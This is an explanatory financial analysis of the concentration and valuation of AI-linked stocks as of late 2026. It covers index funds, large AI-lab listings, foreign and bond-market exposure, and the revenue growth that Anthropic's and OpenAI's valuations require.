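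The equity premium is the extra return investors expect for accepting the risk of shares instead of holding safe bonds. The Federal Reserve estimates it by taking expected profits as a percentage of the share price and subtracting the inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year government bonds. At a forward price-to-earnings ratio of 22, expected profits are 4.5% of the price, so if the bond yields 2% after inflation, the premium is 2.5 percentage points. The premium shrinks when share prices rise faster than expected profits, or when bond yields rise and nothing else changes.

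| Measure for the S&P 500 | March 2000 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the ten largest companies | about 27% | about 40% |
| Forward price-earnings ratio | about 25 | about 22 |
| Cyclically adjusted ratio | about 43 | about 40 |
| Equity premium, in percentage points | about 0 | about 2.5 |

On these measures, the market at the end of 2025 was more concentrated than in 2000 and nearly as expensive. Shares looked like better value relative to bonds than they had in 2000, but mainly because bond yields after inflation were about half as high.

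According to 樊, the Federal Reserve's report of 13 November 2026 showed that the S&P 500's price-earnings ratio was still above its historical median and the equity premium was near the low end of its range, but the forward ratio had fallen over the year because expected profits had risen. The Fed attributed part of the high valuations to enthusiasm for AI, which had cooled somewhat because of worries about companies' capital spending and borrowing plans, according to Yicai's *美联储警示：AI推升资产估值过高带来潜在风险* (2026).

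A falling forward ratio is evidence against the idea that buyers were simply paying more and more for the same profits, but it leaves them exposed if the profit forecasts are wrong. If share prices rise by 10% while analysts raise their profit forecasts by 20%, a forward ratio of 22 falls to about 20. If profits then only match the analysts' original forecast, those who bought at the new price will have paid about 24 times earnings, more than the original 22. The ECB's worry about ambitious earnings expectations is about these forecasts. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that cheaper AI models or trouble raising finance could undermine those expectations.

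The ten-year bond yield rose from a little over 4% at the end of 2025 to 5.02% on 4 December 2026. Unless expected inflation rose as much, that alone will have reduced the premium that shares offer over bonds.

### How index funds pass concentration on to savers

A fund that tracks an index buys every company in proportion to its weight, regardless of whether the price is sensible. Savers who choose such a fund because it seems well spread end up with whatever concentration the market has. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, estimates that index funds hold just under a fifth of all American shares. Alex Chinco and Marco Sammon, who also counted institutions that track an index without using a fund, put the figure at about a third for 2021. Big Business This Week, a business newsletter, puts passive funds at well over half of all investment in American shares,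 which is roughly right for money held in funds but too high for the market as a whole.

The ECB found in 2024 that euro area savers are exposed to the side effects of passive investing mainly through the US market.

It is less settled whether passive funds also increase concentration or merely reproduce it. When savers put money into an index fund, the fund buys the same fraction of every company, perhaps a millionth of Nvidia and a millionth of a small insurer. If all share prices responded equally, they would rise by the same percentage and the weights would not change. But Siciliano (2024), in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review*, concluded that passive funds may raise concentration and may make share prices move together more, which makes markets more volatile. *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms*, by Hao Jiang, Dimitri Vayanos and Lu Zheng, offers a mechanism. New index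 money pushes up the largest firms' share prices by more than the rest, because investors who think a giant company overpriced would have to take a very large and risky position against it to hold its price down.

### New listings and the supply of shares

Index funds also have to make room for newly listed companies, and some very large ones joined the market in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and that Alphabet, already listed, raised $85 billion from new shares earlier that month. Before the summer, bankers expected the listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI to add almost $4 trillion to the value of the American market within months, according to InfoMoney's *Vai faltar comprador?* (2026).

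*Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing* (Scommegna, 2026), a special feature in the ECB's November 2026 review, treats the three as parts of one problem. In the same review, the ECB warned that a wave of large initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies sell shares to the public for the first time, could be a sign of late-cycle exuberance and could leave markets open to an abrupt sell-off, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026).

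Index funds have to buy more of a newly listed company as more of its shares become tradable, because most indices weight a company only by the shares that outsiders can trade. In an index worth $65 trillion, a company worth $1.3 trillion that had sold $81 billion of its shares, as Anthropic did, would start with a weight of about 0.1%. If index funds owned a fifth of the index, they would need to buy $16 billion of the company's shares. Founders, employees and early investors usually have to wait some months before they can sell. If all their shares eventually became tradable, the company's weight would rise to 2% and the funds would need to hold about $260 billion in total.

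Index funds have to find that money from new savings or by selling other shares. If companies worth $4 trillion joined the index, the same calculation implies that the funds would sell about 6% of their other holdings, or a little over 1% of the market. That seems manageable over a year or two, particularly as the people who sell the new shares will probably reinvest some of the proceeds. A bigger concern is that the funds must buy at whatever the price is when the shares enter the index, so savers who never chose to own an AI lab may buy into one near its peak. Rosa (2026), in *IPO da Anthropic acentua concentração da bolsa na IA*, argues that Anthropic's listing deepens the market's concentration in AI. The effect on the index is very small so far, but it will grow as the remaining shares reach the market.

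Opinions differ on whether so many new shares are themselves a warning. Jonas Goltermann of Capital Economics, a research firm, told clients in June that share issuance had surged in 1999, 2007 and 2021, and that a bear market, a long and deep fall in prices, followed each time. This is plausible, because managers like to sell shares when they think the price is high. Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler tested the idea in *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns* (2000) with American data from 1928 to 1997. They found that market returns were poor after years in which companies raised an unusually large part of their new finance from shares rather than debt. That finding may not apply to 2026, because companies also borrowed heavily that year. Debt issues related to advanced computing alone had passed $680 billion by October.

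The banks were calmer. UBS's *Record equity issuance shouldn't be a headwind for equity markets* forecast $200 billion to $350 billion of IPOs for 2026 and possibly more than $400 billion of new shares from companies already listed. James Purcell of the private bank Coutts cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $675 billion in all, a record in dollars but only the 23rd largest of the past 30 years relative to the size of the market. Deutsche Bank noted that companies tend to issue shares when markets are strong, and pointed to the large sums that investors held in money market funds, according to Capitalbolsa's *Las grandes OPV tecnológicas no tienen por qué hundir la Bolsa* (2026). (Large banks earn fees from selling new shares, which is worth bearing in mind.)

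The most specific evidence is in Chase's *Top Market Takeaways*, which reports that the S&P 500 rose in the year after two-thirds of the 25 largest IPOs in history. But the index has risen in roughly three-quarters of all twelve-month periods, so two-thirds is slightly worse than usual, and with only 25 cases the difference could easily be chance. Goltermann's three surges are an even smaller sample, and a list of crashes that followed surges omits any surge without a crash.

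Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share sale in the middle of a sell-off. It had planned to sell 825 million shares for at most $64.35 billion, according to El Español's *Anthropic prepara su salida a bolsa* (2026). So the company had no shortage of buyers that week. They may have paid partly by selling other AI-linked stocks, but the price data can't show whether they did.

### Real profits, or one another's spending

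Defenders of the market's concentration argue, with some force, that the largest companies are worth so much because they earn so much. Nvidia's net profit rose from $4.4 billion in the year to January 2023 to $72.9 billion in the year to January 2025. The hyperscalers were already highly profitable before ChatGPT, from advertising, office software, online shopping and ordinary cloud services. Their strong cash flow let them build data centres with less borrowing, at least until 2026.

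The objection is that one company's spending becomes another's profit immediately, while the company that spent the money records the cost over several years. Suppose a hyperscaler pays $60 billion for chips that cost $25 billion to make. The chipmaker reports a profit of $35 billion this year. The hyperscaler expects to use the chips for six years, so it reports a cost of only $10 billion this year. The two companies' combined profits rise by $25 billion before any customer has paid for AI.

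If the hyperscaler buys no chips next year, the chipmaker's $35 billion profit disappears, but the hyperscaler's $10 billion cost remains. Their combined profits are then $10 billion lower than before the order. Both sets of accounts are correct, but investors who value the chipmaker at 25 times its profit will have added $875 billion to its market value because of one order.

If customers pay more to use the chips than the chips cost, the hyperscaler will earn its money back and the profits will have been sound. But a year or two of fast growth in the index's profits cannot prove that this will happen. Circular financing makes true demand even harder to judge, according to the ECB.

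The two arguments fit different companies. Most of the hyperscalers' existing profits come from customers with no part in the AI build-out and would survive a slump in chip orders. Nvidia is much more exposed, because large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data-centre sales in 2025. So much of the growth in profits since 2022 depends on the build-out, though much of the total does not. A disappointment would probably hit chipmakers' profits first and hardest, but all the large companies' share prices depend to some extent on the same forecast. The effective number of 62 in the illustration is therefore too high, and 8 is too low.

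### Why these figures cannot time a fall

In November 2024 the ECB warned that the concentration of the stock market in a few large firms raised the possibility of an AI-related bubble, according to investingLive's *ECB sounds warning on "bubble" in AI stocks* (2024). A year later it warned of stretched valuations in increasingly concentrated markets, as the trade publication Finadium reported, and it was still worried in November 2026. The S&P 500 gained about 23% between the day of the first warning and 4 December 2026, even after that autumn's correction. The warnings may all have been right about the risk, but they gave investors no usable date for a fall in prices.

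High valuations tend to precede poor returns over ten years or so, but they are of very little use for predicting the next twelve months. A price can stay high for as long as forecasts keep rising, and valuation ratios usually don't show in advance what will end the rise, such as a weak quarter at a large lab or a jump in bond yields.

Index weights also don't measure debt. The 14% loss in the illustration is the same size whether pension savers own the eight companies outright or hedge funds have bought them with borrowed money, but lenders could bear part of it only in the second case.

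## Ownership and trade data: how other countries are exposed

Many shareholders in Nvidia, Microsoft and the other large AI-linked companies live outside the United States. Other countries also make the chips and servers that the hyperscalers buy, list the manufacturers on their own stock exchanges, and lend the hyperscalers money. In its November 2026 review the ECB warned that disappointing news about the adoption of AI could spill over "across asset classes and geographies". How much a country would suffer depends on which of these links it has, since factories can't wait years for orders the way pension funds can wait for share prices to recover.

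### Foreign savings in American shares

The U.S. Treasury surveys foreign holdings of American securities once a year. At the end of June 2025, foreigners owned $19.86 trillion of American shares, up from $16.88 trillion a year earlier. The S&P 500 rose about 14% over that year, which would explain about $2.3 trillion of the $3 trillion increase.

Foreigners then bought much more. In the year to July 2026, their purchases of American shares and fund shares exceeded their sales by $942 billion, the largest twelve-month total since records began in 1985, according to *爆买超6万亿，美债美股，惊现罕见一幕* (证券时报, 2026), an article in a Chinese financial newspaper. *Foreign investors are loving the U.S. stock market* (Peck, 2026), which uses a separate government count, reports that they bought a record $426 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. In July they bought only $3.7 billion.

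The Treasury won't publish even preliminary results for June 2026 until February 2027, but the Federal Reserve's quarterly series, FRED's *Rest of the World; U.S. Corporate Equities; Asset, Market Value Levels* (2026), put foreign holdings at $19.44 trillion at the end of March 2026. A rough estimate for the end of June is nearly $23 trillion, assuming those holdings rose with the S&P 500, which gained 14.9% in the second quarter, and foreigners added their $426 billion. The two official series aren't directly comparable, because the Fed's figure for June 2025 is $1.7 trillion lower than the Treasury's.

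Neither series separates out AI-linked stocks. If foreigners owned Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Broadcom in proportion to those companies' 29% share of the American stock market, nearly $6 trillion of the $19.86 trillion in the Treasury's data was in those six.

Index funds also expose savers abroad to this concentration. American companies made up about 64% of the MSCI ACWI, a widely used index of world shares, at the end of 2025. A Belgian with €10,000 in a fund tracking it had about €6,400 in American shares, including about €1,900 in the same six companies.

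Investment funds are the main owners in the euro area. Research for the ECB's May 2026 review found that euro area investors had doubled their overall holdings of shares over ten years and quadrupled their holdings of American ones, according to Cyprus Mail's *technology sector valuations raise concerns for euro area investors* (2026). Insurers hold less, partly because EU rules make them set aside roughly €39 of capital, before adjustments, for every €100 of shares listed in rich countries. Britain's traditional final-salary pension schemes keep less than a fifth of their money in shares, so British savers are exposed mostly through newer workplace pensions and ordinary funds. Japanese life insurers mainly own bonds, but Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund aims to keep a quarter of its assets in foreign shares, which probably meant about $300 billion of American shares in autumn 2025.

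A fund with a fixed target for foreign shares, like the Japanese fund, has to buy when their prices fall. Suppose a fund worth 100 has 25 in foreign shares, and those shares lose 20%. The fund now has 20 in foreign shares out of a total of 95, and must buy another 3.75 to get back to 25%. A hedge fund with borrowed money would have to sell after the same loss. The effect of a price fall therefore depends heavily on which kind of foreign investor owns the shares, and the official data don't distinguish between them well.

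### Holdings that pass through fund centres

| Place | American shares held, June 2025 ($ billion) | Shares as a percentage of all its American securities |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | 2,160 | 68% |
| Canada | 2,065 | 71% |
| United Kingdom | 2,057 | 59% |
| Ireland | 1,469 | 66% |
| Luxembourg | 1,357 | 51% |
| Japan | 1,169 | 41% |
| Norway | 826 | 74% |
| South Korea | 592 | 74% |
| Germany | 572 | 72% |
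| Mainland China | 344 | 27% |
| Taiwan | 172 | 20% |

In the Treasury's data, the Cayman Islands, Ireland and Luxembourg together hold a quarter of all foreign-owned American shares, though their combined population is only about six million. The data go by the holder's country of legal residence, according to the notes to FRED's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of All U.S. Long-Term Securities*. If a German buys an index fund registered in Dublin, the fund's American shares count as Irish. Germany's $572 billion therefore understates what Germans own, and the same is true of the figures for Italy and France.

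Some of the $2.16 trillion attributed to the Cayman Islands is American money, because hedge funds register there for tax reasons and many of their investors are American. This makes total foreign ownership smaller than it looks. Ownership by ordinary European savers, however, is larger than the country figures suggest.

The U.S. Treasury also cautions that the data may not attribute securities in overseas custody accounts to their actual owners. Belgium, for example, appears to own $600 billion of American corporate bonds, more than Britain or Japan, probably because Euroclear, a Brussels firm, holds securities for investors from all over the world. *Treasury Reports $199.8 Billion Net TIC Inflow for August 2026* (2026) gives a similar warning for all long-term securities.

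The survey also leaves out derivatives, such as contracts that pay a fund the return on Nvidia shares it doesn't own, and it doesn't record whether an owner has borrowed. It excludes holdings of 10% or more of a company, which count as direct investment and appear elsewhere. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, owned about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, so the survey probably leaves out its stake.

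### Chipmakers in foreign indices

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, made up a little over 40% of Taiwan's main share index, the TAIEX, at the end of 2025. That is about the combined weight of the ten largest companies in the S&P 500. The effective number of stocks in the TAIEX was therefore at most about six, however many companies it includes. A 40% fall in TSMC would have lowered the index by at least 16% if other share prices had stayed the same.

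Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which make the memory chips that AI processors need, made up about a third of South Korea's KOSPI index at the same date, and both stocks rose steeply in 2026. Japan's Nikkei 225 weights companies by the price of a single share, so a few expensive shares dominate it. Advantest, which makes chip-testing equipment, Tokyo Electron, which makes machines for chip factories, and SoftBank made up roughly a quarter of the index in late 2025. Their weights were much smaller in the broader TOPIX index. In Europe, the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, was the largest member of the Euro Stoxx 50, at around 8%.

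This weakens a common defence against concentration in American shares, buying emerging-market shares too. Taiwan made up 24.8% of the MSCI Emerging Markets Index on 30 April 2026, more than any other country, according to MSCI's *Taiwan Becomes the Largest Weight in the EM Index* (2026). Technology companies made up nearly 37% of the index, up from 31.8% a month earlier, mainly because shares in Korean memory makers had risen so fast.

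A company counts towards the stock index of the country where its shares trade, but its owners may live elsewhere. Foreigners own more than 70% of TSMC and about half of Samsung and SK Hynix. If TSMC's share price halved, most of the direct loss would fall on investors outside Taiwan, many of them American. Taiwan would still be exposed through TSMC's factories, workers and electricity contracts.

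### Exports and growth

Taiwan exported about $641 billion of goods in 2025, 35% more than the year before. Chips and other electronic components, servers, computers and communications equipment made up roughly three-quarters of the total. These categories also include laptops and phone parts, but servers for American data centres explain much of the increase in exports. The economy grew by about 8.6%, its fastest rate since 2010, and most of that growth came from exports.

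South Korea also depends on one product, but less heavily. Its chip exports rose by about $31 billion in 2025, to $173 billion, or 24% of all exports. Total exports rose by only $26 billion, so its other exports fell slightly. Despite the chip boom, the economy grew by just 1%. At the start of 2026 the Bank of Korea forecast growth of 1.8% for the year, and its governor, Rhee Chang-yong, said it would be 1.4% without the IT sector. The memory boom that followed has probably widened that gap.

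A country's AI exports are worth more than the income it earns from them. A server shipped from Taiwan may contain Korean memory and American-designed processors, and only the value that Taiwanese firms add becomes Taiwanese income. But export figures also leave out some income, because Taiwanese companies assemble many servers in Mexico. These count as Mexican exports, although part of the profit goes to Taiwan.

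Japanese and Dutch suppliers of chipmaking equipment can lose many of their orders even while chip sales are still growing. Suppose a chipmaker has 100 machines and replaces five of them each year. It needs 25 new machines to expand by 20%, but only 15 to expand by 10%. Slowing its expansion from 20% to 10% therefore cuts its supplier's orders by 40%, even though its output is still growing.

### Big tech's borrowing in euros

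European investors have also become lenders to the hyperscalers. The five hyperscalers had about €40 billion of euro-denominated bonds outstanding in August 2026, slightly more than 1% of the standard indices of euro corporate bonds, according to *Big tech, big debt*, an article on the ECB's blog (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026). But they accounted for nearly 10% of new euro bonds from non-financial companies. If they keep borrowing at that rate, their weight in the indices will keep rising as older bonds mature. Amazon and Alphabet were the largest non-financial issuers of euro bonds in 2026, and an Amazon sale was the biggest ever in that market.

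Hyperscaler bonds are safe by the usual measures. Rating agencies often rate the companies AA- or better, while most euro area companies fall between A and BBB. Duquerroy and colleagues warn that these ratings may rest on wrong assumptions about future revenue. Investors have become a little more careful since the middle of 2026, when demand for new hyperscaler bonds weakened relative to supply and their credit spreads (the extra interest a borrower pays above a safe government bond) began to rise. Other companies' spreads stayed stable.

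Hyperscalers also borrow for longer than most companies. Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in pounds in February 2026. When spreads rise, a long bond loses much more value than a short one. If a bond pays 4% a year and investors demand 5%, its price falls by about 4% with five years left and by about 12.5% with twenty. Vaz Cruz (2026) examines this concentration of long-dated debt in a few names in *Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market*, a box in the ECB's November review. According to the ECB's summary of the box, the bonds are mismatched with what they pay for, since AI equipment loses its value quickly. A hyperscaler that expects its chips to last six years would have to replace them three times before a twenty-year bond fell due.

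The main buyers, insurers and pension funds, seem well suited to hold such debt because they owe money decades from now and rarely have to sell in a hurry. The ECB reports early evidence that they hold modestly more hyperscaler bonds than the index would imply. Even a 12.5% loss on the whole €40 billion would be only €5 billion, spread over the many institutions in the euro area and beyond that own the bonds.

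The greater risk is to other borrowers. As hyperscalers' weight grows, euro credit spreads move more closely with American share prices, so European bonds protect savers less well against a fall in American shares. A German manufacturer with no involvement in AI could then pay more to borrow because of a bad quarter at an American lab. Duquerroy and colleagues describe how other companies' borrowing costs could rise even without a sell-off, because investors with limited room in their portfolios may drop other bonds to buy very large new ones. They found little sign of this by August 2026. Demand for euro area companies' bonds had stayed strong, although some European companies reportedly avoided selling bonds on the same day as a hyperscaler.

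### Norway and Taiwan

Norway is exposed almost entirely through its savings. It held $826 billion of American shares in June 2025, nearly $150,000 for each resident, and most of them belong to the state fund that invests its oil income. If 29% of those holdings were in the six large AI-linked companies and their shares fell by 40%, Norway would lose about $96 billion, or 19% of a year's national income.

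A loss of $96 billion would have very little effect at first, because the fund has no lenders or depositors. Under the government's budget rule, the state should spend about 3% of the fund's value a year over time, so the loss would eventually cut public spending by about $2.9 billion a year, or 0.6% of national income. Governments can phase in such cuts over several years.

Taiwan has only $172 billion in American shares, and a 40% fall in the same six companies would cost it about $20 billion. It is more exposed through production. Suppose it exports $250 billion of AI hardware a year, and half of that value is earned in Taiwan while the rest pays for imported parts. AI hardware would then bring in $125 billion of income, about 14% of an economy of roughly $900 billion. If orders fell by 30%, Taiwan would lose $37.5 billion, or about 4% of national income, perhaps within a year. Workers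 would lose overtime and then jobs, suppliers would struggle to repay their banks, and tax revenue would drop.

Growth would also slow if orders merely stopped rising. If those exports rose from $170 billion to $250 billion in one year, they would add about 4.5 percentage points to growth that year, but they would add nothing the next year if they stayed at $250 billion.

Norway's loss would be more than twice as large as Taiwan's in dollars, but Taiwan's would do more immediate damage. This simple calculation leaves out two things that would help protect Taiwan. Its chipmakers would buy fewer foreign machines, which would move some of the loss to the Netherlands and Japan, and its central bank has about $600 billion in foreign reserves.

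South Korea has both kinds of exposure. Brad Setser of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that as Samsung's and SK Hynix's share prices soared, Korean investors hit limits on how much they could hold in one company. They had to invest elsewhere and, according to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报), put more than $200 billion into foreign shares, mostly American ones. A Korean fund that swaps SK Hynix for an American index fund holds shares in more companies, but many of them depend on the same data centres.

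### The dollar

A foreigner who owns American shares also owns dollars. If the shares return s and the dollar changes by d against the holder's own currency, the holder's return is

(1 + s)(1 + d) − 1.

If shares fall by 20% and the dollar falls by 10%, the loss is 28%. If the dollar rises by 10% instead, the loss is only 12%.

The dollar has fallen in some past downturns and risen in others. In 2002 the S&P 500 lost 22% including dividends and the dollar lost 15% against the euro, so an investor in the euro area lost 34%. In 2008 the index lost 37%, but the dollar rose 36% against the pound, so a British investor lost only about 14%. Investors bought dollars that year because they considered American government bonds safe.

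George Saravelos of Deutsche Bank thinks the pattern may be changing. In the year to June 2026, foreign purchases of American shares averaged 2.8% of American national income and purchases of US government bonds 2%, the first time this century that share purchases were larger. If share purchases now support the dollar, it should rise and fall with investors' confidence, so when confidence drops, foreigners would lose on both their shares and the currency. Peck also links the dollar's rise in the summer of 2026 to the inflow into shares, along with higher American interest rates and more expensive oil, and notes that such inflows can reverse.

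But the evidence for a lasting change is thin, since it covers about a year of unusually strong share prices. In a real panic the dollar could still rise, because companies and banks around the world need dollars to repay their dollar debts. The last time more foreign money entered the United States in a quarter was at the start of 2020, when the pandemic set off a scramble for dollars.

Some funds avoid currency risk by hedging, which means agreeing in advance to sell dollars at a fixed rate. A fully hedged fund loses 20% when shares fall by 20%, whatever the dollar does. But if the dollar rises by 10% during a sell-off, a fund that has hedged $100 million must pay out about $10 million in cash, and it doesn't receive the matching currency gain on its shares until it sells them. It may have to sell assets to raise the money.

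### Emerging economies with thin reserves

The countries least able to cope with an AI slump may be ones that own few American shares and export no chips, but have borrowed in dollars. A stronger dollar reduces a British pension fund's losses on American shares, but it makes these countries' debt more expensive to repay.

Suppose a country's central bank has $20 billion in foreign reserves, and its government, banks and companies owe foreigners $30 billion over the next year. In ordinary times lenders renew most of these loans. If they renew only half, the country must repay $15 billion from its reserves, leaving $5 billion for imported fuel, food and medicine. Its currency will probably collapse well before the reserves run out, because anyone who expects this has reason to sell first. A traditional rule of thumb is that reserves should at least cover all foreign debt due within a year,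 and this country falls $10 billion short.

Funds can also pass the shock on to countries with hardly any AI industry. When savers withdraw $100 million from a fund tracking the MSCI Emerging Markets Index, it sells about $25 million of Taiwanese shares and $75 million of shares from other countries. The poorest borrowing countries are mostly too small to be in that index, so for them the greater danger is that lenders stop buying risky bonds of any kind.

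The autumn of 2026 was a bad time for such a shock because energy was already expensive and major central banks were raising interest rates. An AI slump might bring some relief by reducing demand for energy and giving the Federal Reserve a reason to cut rates, but this may come too late for a country with debt due the next month.

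## Company results: slowing growth and the pricing of private AI firms

Taiwan's factory orders and Norway's oil savings depend on how fast AI companies' sales grow. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before its listing. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third.

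Anthropic's costs rose faster than its revenue. Operating expenses went from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. The company mainly blames computing power that it bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that this short-term computing cost $5 billion for the quarter. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth by about $600 million.

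Anthropic's loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without them, the company would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its own adjusted margin, which leaves out these charges and the shares it gives to staff, fell from 19% to 15%.

The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but Sacra attributes $21.9 billion of it to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If a lender pays $100 for a note that converts into ten shares worth $10 each, and the share price then rises to $30, the company owes shares worth $300. It must record a $200 loss, although it has paid out no cash. In the first nine months of 2026, such adjustments made up $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss, according to AP's *Anthropic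 posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The operating loss over the same months was $1.3 billion. If Anthropic's value had fallen instead, the notes would have produced a gain.

### When slower growth still means larger gains

If revenue of 100 grows by 40% and then by 30%, it rises by 40 in the first period and by 42 in the second. In general, after growth at a rate g, the next gain is larger than the last one as long as the new growth rate is above

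g/(1 + g).

After growing by 144% in the second quarter, Anthropic needed to grow by 59% in the third to add as much revenue again. It grew by 47%, adding about $5.4 billion, compared with $6.9 billion in the second quarter. Adding back the $600 million of price cuts would still leave the third-quarter increase smaller, though lower prices may have brought in extra use. To add more than $5.4 billion in the fourth quarter, Anthropic would have to grow by at least 32%.

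Including OpenAI changes the picture. Its revenue rose almost 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, after growing 18% in the second, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). In the table, Anthropic's first-quarter revenue comes from Fortune (2026), and OpenAI's is calculated from its later growth.

| Revenue in 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
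|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Both | 10.4 | 18.3 | 27.0 |
| Increase for both together | | 7.9 (76%) | 8.7 (47%) |

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue grew by a much smaller percentage in the third quarter than in the second, but by more dollars. Some of Anthropic's apparent slowdown may therefore be customers moving to OpenAI, which had cut its prices aggressively. The combined totals are approximate because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

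Quarterly figures can also hide a slowdown. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with about $50 billion of annualised revenue, or about $4.2 billion a month. If monthly revenue stayed there until the end of the year, the fourth quarter would bring in $12.5 billion, 25% more than the third, even though monthly sales had not grown since September. Monthly revenue may have been roughly flat in the autumn, since Xinhua's report on the sell-off of 4 December also put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November.

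OpenAI is also much further from making a profit. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion in the third quarter, and it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in.

### The cloud businesses

The cloud figures show no slowdown. Amazon (2026) reported that sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, grew 39.3% year over year in the third quarter, the fastest growth in nearly five years. Growth in the second quarter was 37%. AWS's operating profit rose 55% to $17.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

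AWS's sales are not independent evidence of demand for AI, however, because the labs are among its customers. Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.9 billion in the third. Some of that went to Amazon, which also owns part of Anthropic. Cloud sales can therefore keep growing after a lab's sales slow, as long as the lab has investors' money to spend.

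Amazon's shares fell 7% after it published these results. Over the twelve months to September, the company spent $42.4 billion more cash than its business brought in, after a surplus of $14.8 billion in the previous twelve months. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by 40% in each of the next two years and to sell more than $1 trillion a year within five to ten years, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). AWS's annualised revenue is $184 billion, so it would reach $1 trillion in about five years at 40% annual growth or ten years at 18%. These two growth rates would justify very different amounts of spending on data centres today.

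### What growth the valuations need

Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, about 21 times its annualised revenue of $47 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*, 2026). PitchBook (2026), a firm that collects data on private companies, estimated that the valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 40% to 50%.

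To reach the forecast revenue from the third quarter's annualised $68 billion, Anthropic would have to grow by 52% to 63% a year, or 11% to 13% a quarter. That is about one-fourth of its third-quarter growth rate. Growth could therefore slow a great deal more and still meet the forecast, but Anthropic would have to sustain the slower rate for nearly four years.

A price war or a long period of expensive computing could squeeze Anthropic's margin and hurt its valuation more than a few quarters of slower sales would. PitchBook estimated that the company's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter, inside the required range, but that a margin below 35% would cut its fair value by 70% to 81%.

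Anthropic's listing raised the revenue growth needed to justify its valuation. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). If investors want a return of 12% a year, the company must be worth $2.64 trillion in five years. If its shares then sell for 25 times profit, as a mature technology firm's might, it needs a yearly profit of $106 billion. If it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, it needs revenue of $423 billion, which takes growth of 44% a year. At the price of $114.44 on the morning of 4 December, the same calculation gives 54% a year. If growth averaged 30%, the shares would be worth about $49 today under the same assumptions.

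OpenAI was worth $852 billion after it raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference (2026). On the same assumptions, its revenue needs to grow 37% a year from the current $50 billion. That is slower than the growth Anthropic needs, but OpenAI also has to go from an adjusted margin of −109% to a profit margin of 25%.

### How a small sale prices a whole company

A private company has no daily market price. Its valuation is the price a few investors agreed to pay for new shares in its latest funding round, multiplied by the total number of shares. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The new investors bought about 6.7% of the company, and the price they paid set the value of the rest.

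The multiplication treats all shares as equally valuable, but new investors usually buy preferred shares, which have protections that founders' and employees' ordinary shares lack. The most common is the investors' right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders are paid if another company buys the firm.

Suppose a start-up is equally likely to sell for $1.9 billion or $100 million, so it is worth $1 billion on average. Investors pay $145 million for preferred shares that make up 10% of the company. If it sells for $1.9 billion, they take their 10%, or $190 million. If it sells for $100 million, they are paid first and take all of it. They receive $145 million on average, so the price is fair. But if $145 million buys 10%, the whole company appears to be worth $1.45 billion, 45% more than its average value.

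In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev (2020) estimated the fair value of 135 American start-ups with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each class of shares from legal filings, then modelled how each company's value might change before a sale or listing and what each class of shareholder would receive. A company's fair value was the total value at which its newest preferred shares were worth exactly what investors had paid. Reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and 14 were more than double it. Almost half of the companies had a fair value below $1 billion.

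The average probably doesn't apply to OpenAI, whose $852 billion valuation it would cut to about $576 billion. Most companies in the sample were worth a few billion dollars, and a larger firm could have bought them. Very few firms could buy a lab for several hundred billion, so the labs' investors will most likely cash out through a listing, when preferred shares normally turn into ordinary ones and lose their protections. But those protections are worth more when a company's future is more uncertain, as the AI labs' futures certainly are. The study may be a better guide to the many smaller private AI firms.

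The method also assumes that the new investors paid the right price, and uses that price only to value the other shares. If those investors were too optimistic about AI, the true overstatement is larger. Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion, half a year after the $965 billion round. That does not suggest the round overstated its value, but it is a weak test because revenue had grown so much in between.

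### Paper gains in other companies' profits

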